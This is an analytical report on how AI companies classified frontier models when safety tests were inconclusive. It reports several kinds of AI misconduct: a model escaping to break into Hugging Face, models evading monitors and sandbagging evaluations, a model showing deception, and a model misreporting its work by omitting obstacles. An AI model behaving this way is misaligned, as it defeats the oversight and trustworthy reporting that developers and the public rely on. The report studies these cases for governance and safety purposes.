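The companies have also separated their legal documents from their voluntary ones. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, it said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for the same purpose and states in its scaling policy that separate documents will cover legal requirements that differ from the policy. This separation is convenient because statutes define catastrophic risk in their own ways. It may also mean that a company's legally binding promises are narrower than the ones it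 advertises, since a regulator would look first to the document written to satisfy the law.

California has already taken OpenAI to court. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety. An incident is easier for a state to prove than a poor safety argument, because a prosecutor can show that a system broke into another company's computers without establishing how much evidence OpenAI should have had before running it.

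## What the companies did when tests could not settle the question

Several times since May 2025, a company has had to classify a model after tests showed neither that it was dangerous nor that it was safe. In some cases the company made a precautionary designation, and in others it declared the model below the threshold on evidence that outsiders found weak.

### Two precautionary designations in 2025

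Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under version 2.2 of its policy, which required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless the company could show otherwise. The result closest to the limit came from the trial on planning a biological weapon, where Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53, below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 for acceptable risk.

Opus 4 therefore narrowly passed. The limit corresponded to a score of 70%, seven points above the average of the group using Opus 4. Because each group had only eight to ten people, a single participant scoring 56 to 70 points higher would have raised the average to the limit. Anthropic judged that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 protections and applied them, without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold.

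Once Anthropic had made that judgement, version 2.2 required the protections. But Anthropic could have judged differently and defended an ordinary release by citing the limit it had set beforehand. The rule-out standard was effective here because staff applied it strictly to a result near that limit.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability that defines High.

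OpenAI did more than its framework required, because its Safety Advisory Group could have found the model below High. Once OpenAI had made the High designation, it could deploy the model only with sufficient safeguards. OpenAI later said that it had already described, in June 2025, how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and add security controls as its models approached High in biology.

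Both companies thus had protections ready, or nearly ready, when the doubt arose. This made caution much easier than it would be for a company that had to build new safeguards or stop training. OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the dispute over misalignment safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and a survey of sixteen people

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached AI R&D-4, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 2.2 was still in force, so Anthropic had to make the case that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold.

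Anthropic wrote in its system card that Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", as quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (lifearchitect, 2026). On one task, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold. The threshold for the task was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work, according to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. The test can therefore no longer rule out that the model could replace a researcher, though the result does not show that it could, because a researcher's job includes much more than making programs faster.

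The card also gave estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity, ranging from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%, or twice as much work as before. These are large gains, but they do not settle whether the model could do the job alone, because a human researcher was still doing it.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could serve as a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

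On 10 February Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The same day it published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic argued there that the risk of the model acting by itself in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The report did not cover catastrophes that people cause intentionally.

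Under version 2.2, a precautionary designation would have required the ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case on misalignment. Anthropic was already releasing Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections, and it wrote the sabotage report to meet the standard for the affirmative case. It did most of what a designation would have required while maintaining that the model was below the threshold. The main difference was that Anthropic wrote the report to keep a separate promise, not because the policy's default required it. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a policy that did not include the default.

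### What outsiders made of the survey

The survey also supported Anthropic's first Risk Report under version 3, published in February 2026. There, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with this conclusion but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it.

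METR objected mainly to the survey's lowest answer, which respondents would have chosen whether they saw a 1% or a 49% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, all would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. A 40% chance is far too high to show that a model is unlikely to have an ability. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely" (below 1%), or letting people give any percentage.

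METR also thought that the survey's wording might have pushed people towards low answers. The title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic told staff at the start that it would use the survey to rule that level "out or in", and the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that staff came under strong pressure, but it noted that people may give more reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey.

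One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR therefore considered it inaccurate for Anthropic to say that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement. METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because its own trials with software developers had shown that this is difficult.

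METR raised two further objections to the argument itself. First, Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, such as biology, without explicitly arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was probably true but wanted evidence. Second, AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing every researcher. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, a survey about replacing staff could miss the danger. Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold had the same limitation, although the next threshold covered a dramatic acceleration.

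METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion for other reasons. It had run its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it substantially automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared a capability index, examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it. METR found this material meaningful but not sufficient, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion without the outside evidence.

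Much of that outside evidence, including the months of uneventful public use, did not exist when Anthropic made its decision, so METR's later agreement does not show that Anthropic had met version 2.2's standard in February. On a strict reading of that standard, Anthropic should have made the designation, but on a lenient one, the answers of its staff, who knew the model better than anyone else, and the mistakes they had seen it make were enough to call a crossing unlikely.

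METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication because the review process was still a pilot. Anthropic redacted nothing and allowed METR to publish criticism of Anthropic's main evidence.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reached a similar verdict to METR's. He thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 protections, but said "the system for that has broken down", because the company could no longer use its rule-out tests and relied on a staff survey instead. He thought the other companies' systems were worse. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* raises the related problem that a company's search for misalignment becomes circular if it uses the suspect model to help with the search.

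### Claude Opus 5.5 under the new policy

In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 of its safety framework required only this statement of belief.

Because Anthropic had changed the threshold's wording in May, it could find that Opus 5.5 gave an expert team substantial help and still conclude that the model was below the threshold.

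Anthropic also cleared Mythos 5.1 that month despite some uncertainty. Sixteen months earlier, it had put Opus 4 under stronger protections because of such uncertainty. Taking the same precaution for novel weapons would have been much harder, because Anthropic does not say it expects to meet the security standard it recommends for models over the novel-weapons threshold.

### GPT-6 Astra between 7 August and 3 September 2026

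OpenAI had a similar doubt about its highest threshold in August 2026. On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.
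- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's framework requires the company to have sufficient safeguards during development and to halt development until it has specified them. Neither requirement mentions a model that OpenAI merely cannot rule out as Critical.

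Before it had an answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and said it would test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

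OpenAI paused only part of its development. On 18 August it reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the strictest requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused until staff could move them to secure environments. Staff gave priority to moving safety and alignment work. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also covered certain Astra training. OpenAI restarted its largest frontier run on 28 August.

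OpenAI made its formal finding on 1 September. In *Path to Astra*, it reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. During the test it also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack.

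Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

The definition of Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, but these expert tests covered two. OpenAI's finding therefore required some extrapolation, although benchmarks and other assessments supported it. OpenAI used the new evidence to move from "cannot rule out" to "we now believe". Even with this extrapolation, the finding left less room for doubt than the one in August.

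### Whether OpenAI followed its instruction to halt

OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical on 1 September, 25 days after its first announcement. If it had done so on 7 August, the instruction to halt would have applied in full, because OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards. In the post announcing the finding, OpenAI specified that the safeguards had to stop malicious people from using Astra for severe cyberattacks, and detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It also announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The instruction to halt therefore never forced a complete stop.

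This sequence can be read as compliance. Version 2 restricts only a model that "reaches" Critical, so OpenAI did not have to do anything extra in August, but it paused costly work. It used the time to write and test the safeguards the framework had not specified, so it had them when the finding came. The pause also covered the work that lacked adequate controls, which posed most of the danger the instruction addresses.

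On a stricter reading, the doubt itself counts as reaching the threshold, as it did under Anthropic's version 2.2. By that standard, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August, not just the work that did not meet the new requirements, until it had specified the Critical safeguards. OpenAI also decided for itself which controls were enough for work to resume, and published them in posts rather than in the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the framework dates from 2023.

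The decision thus fell between the two standards. OpenAI held back work without having established the danger, which is much more than a rule-in standard requires, but it did less than its own rule for Critical models required. It has since described the obligation more broadly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment because of Astra's cyber capabilities and autonomy.

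### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the finding. The question had become whether the safeguards were sufficient, and version 2 applies a rule-out standard to that question.

For misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with eight different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success, would still get at least one through about half the time. OpenAI therefore also had classifiers screen requests, refused a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher-risk, and initially gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

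OpenAI tested for misalignment with an evaluation modelled on the Hugging Face breach. It gave models the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation during which its agents had broken out, and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards attempted such an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

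These are real improvements, but they do not show that the behaviour is absent. Zero attempts in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the flags fell only by half. OpenAI also reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

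That result weakens the argument that monitoring will catch a misaligned model, which is one of the five claims OpenAI can make about misalignment. OpenAI answered that the model had done this only when instructed to, and that the company regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. But the evidence of alignment came largely from tests. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

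The advisory group could still be confident on this evidence, because containment or limited access can make up for weaker proof of alignment. Without published efficacy thresholds, an outsider cannot tell whether Astra passed comfortably or narrowly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

A few weeks later OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1, which had reportedly shown deception in internal tests. Hale (2026) reported the decision on 29 September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI confirmed it in November and named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that it holds back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards".

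OpenAI's explanation does not identify the standard. If GPT-6.1 was Critical in cybersecurity like its predecessor, version 2 of its framework required misalignment safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, and bad alignment results would count against those safeguards. But OpenAI needs only one adequate claim for each route to harm, so it could have tried to justify the release by arguing that monitoring or restricted access would contain the model, and it chose not to. The framework did not clearly forbid the release, though it may have made it harder to defend.

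On 17 November, seven weeks after the press reports, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's findings that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model is harder to test and more dangerous if it misbehaves.

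OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra met High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released externally at that level. It used five tests, in which the model had to:

- find the cause of failed research experiments from their code and logs;
- write a fast program for an OpenAI chip;
- shorten the training of a small language model;
- improve an already-trained model within a fixed budget;
- build models for machine-learning competitions.

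This was a positive finding, not a precautionary one. In the card's contents, biology has tests for both High and Critical, while AI self-improvement has tests for High and some additional informational assessments. Readers therefore have less information for judging how far the model is from Critical in AI self-improvement, where OpenAI's definition is hardest to test in advance.

Tests left GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capability unsettled. OpenAI found that the model was High but not Critical, after its scores fell slightly on the High-level biological tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones. Outside testers disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both improvements and regressions, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at inventing new threats.

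Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, whether or not deliberately. He doubts that it deserved the Critical label but is not confident. Version 2 prescribes no outcome for such a conflict, so OpenAI could keep the model at High. OpenAI did begin preparing for Critical by developing four representative scenarios for its analysis of biological threats. In August, when it could not rule out Critical in cybersecurity, it had announced the doubt and paused work. In November, it was under less pressure to do the same because Astra already had strong cybersecurity protections, though these do little to stop a request about a pathogen.

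### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's first well-known case came in August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini that reasons longer before answering. Google reported in the model card that the model had reached the early-warning alert threshold for help with CBRN weapons. Google did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level, and released it to paying subscribers.

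Version 2.0 of Google's framework required only a response plan after such an alert. Three months earlier, when Opus 4 came similarly close to a biological threshold, Anthropic's rule required restrictions because tests could not settle whether the model had crossed it.

In 2026, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several thresholds, as Mowshowitz noted. For stealth and situational awareness, a model counts as reaching the tracked level if Google cannot rule it out, so Google had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Google has no such rule for the other thresholds. If it assessed their risk as though the model had reached them, it did more than its definitions required.

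### The decisions compared

The table lists the decisions in chronological order. The last column separates what a framework required from what the company chose to do.

| Model | Rule in force | What remained uncertain | Decision | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2: treat the threshold as crossed unless shown otherwise | Help with weapon planning 2.53 times the baseline, close to the limit of 2.8 | ASL-3 protections | Yes, once Anthropic judged that it could not rule out the need |
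| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI 2: no set outcome | Whether it could meaningfully help novices | Treated as High in biology | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Google 2.0: response plan after an alert | Distance from the critical CBRN level | Released | Plan required; no showing required for release |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Anthropic 2.2 | Tests saturated; survey of 16 staff | Judged below AI R&D-4, with a sabotage report | Report voluntary; a strict reading required a designation |
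| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August 2026 | OpenAI 2: safeguards and a halt once Critical | Whether it was Critical in cybersecurity | Work without the new controls paused | Not explicitly; short of the halt for a Critical model |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1–3 September 2026 | OpenAI 2: safeguards must sufficiently minimise risk | Reliability of alignment and monitoring | Found Critical, then released with limits | Safeguards required; OpenAI judged them sufficient |
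| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic 3.4: state belief and explain risk | Whether it could replace scarce specialists | Judged below the novel-weapons threshold | Statement required; no showing required |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI 2 | Alignment | Release shelved | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | Google 3.1: doubt counts only for stealth | Several thresholds not ruled out | Assessed against tracked and critical levels | For stealth, yes |
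| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | OpenAI 2: no set outcome | Conflicting results in biology | Kept at High, not Critical | No set outcome |

These cases show that a company will sometimes restrict a model because of doubt alone, even if its framework does not require it to. They don't show how often this happens, because the total number of doubtful cases is unknown. Four cautious decisions in five doubtful cases would be a much better record than four in fifty. Cautious decisions may also be more likely to become public, since a precautionary designation makes a better announcement than a borderline result that staff resolved in favour of ordinary treatment. Companies publish system cards for models they release, but an internal model may never have one.

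Harmless releases don't settle the question either. If nobody misuses a model, the safeguards may have worked, the model may never have had the ability, or nobody capable may have tried. METR could cite months of uneventful use of Opus 4.6 because automating a whole field of science would be hard to hide, but a person who gets useful help with a pathogen would leave no such public trace.

OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous, so a model outside those groups went unmonitored unless someone had reason to worry about it. This was a rule-in default, and outsiders learned of it only because the model escaped.
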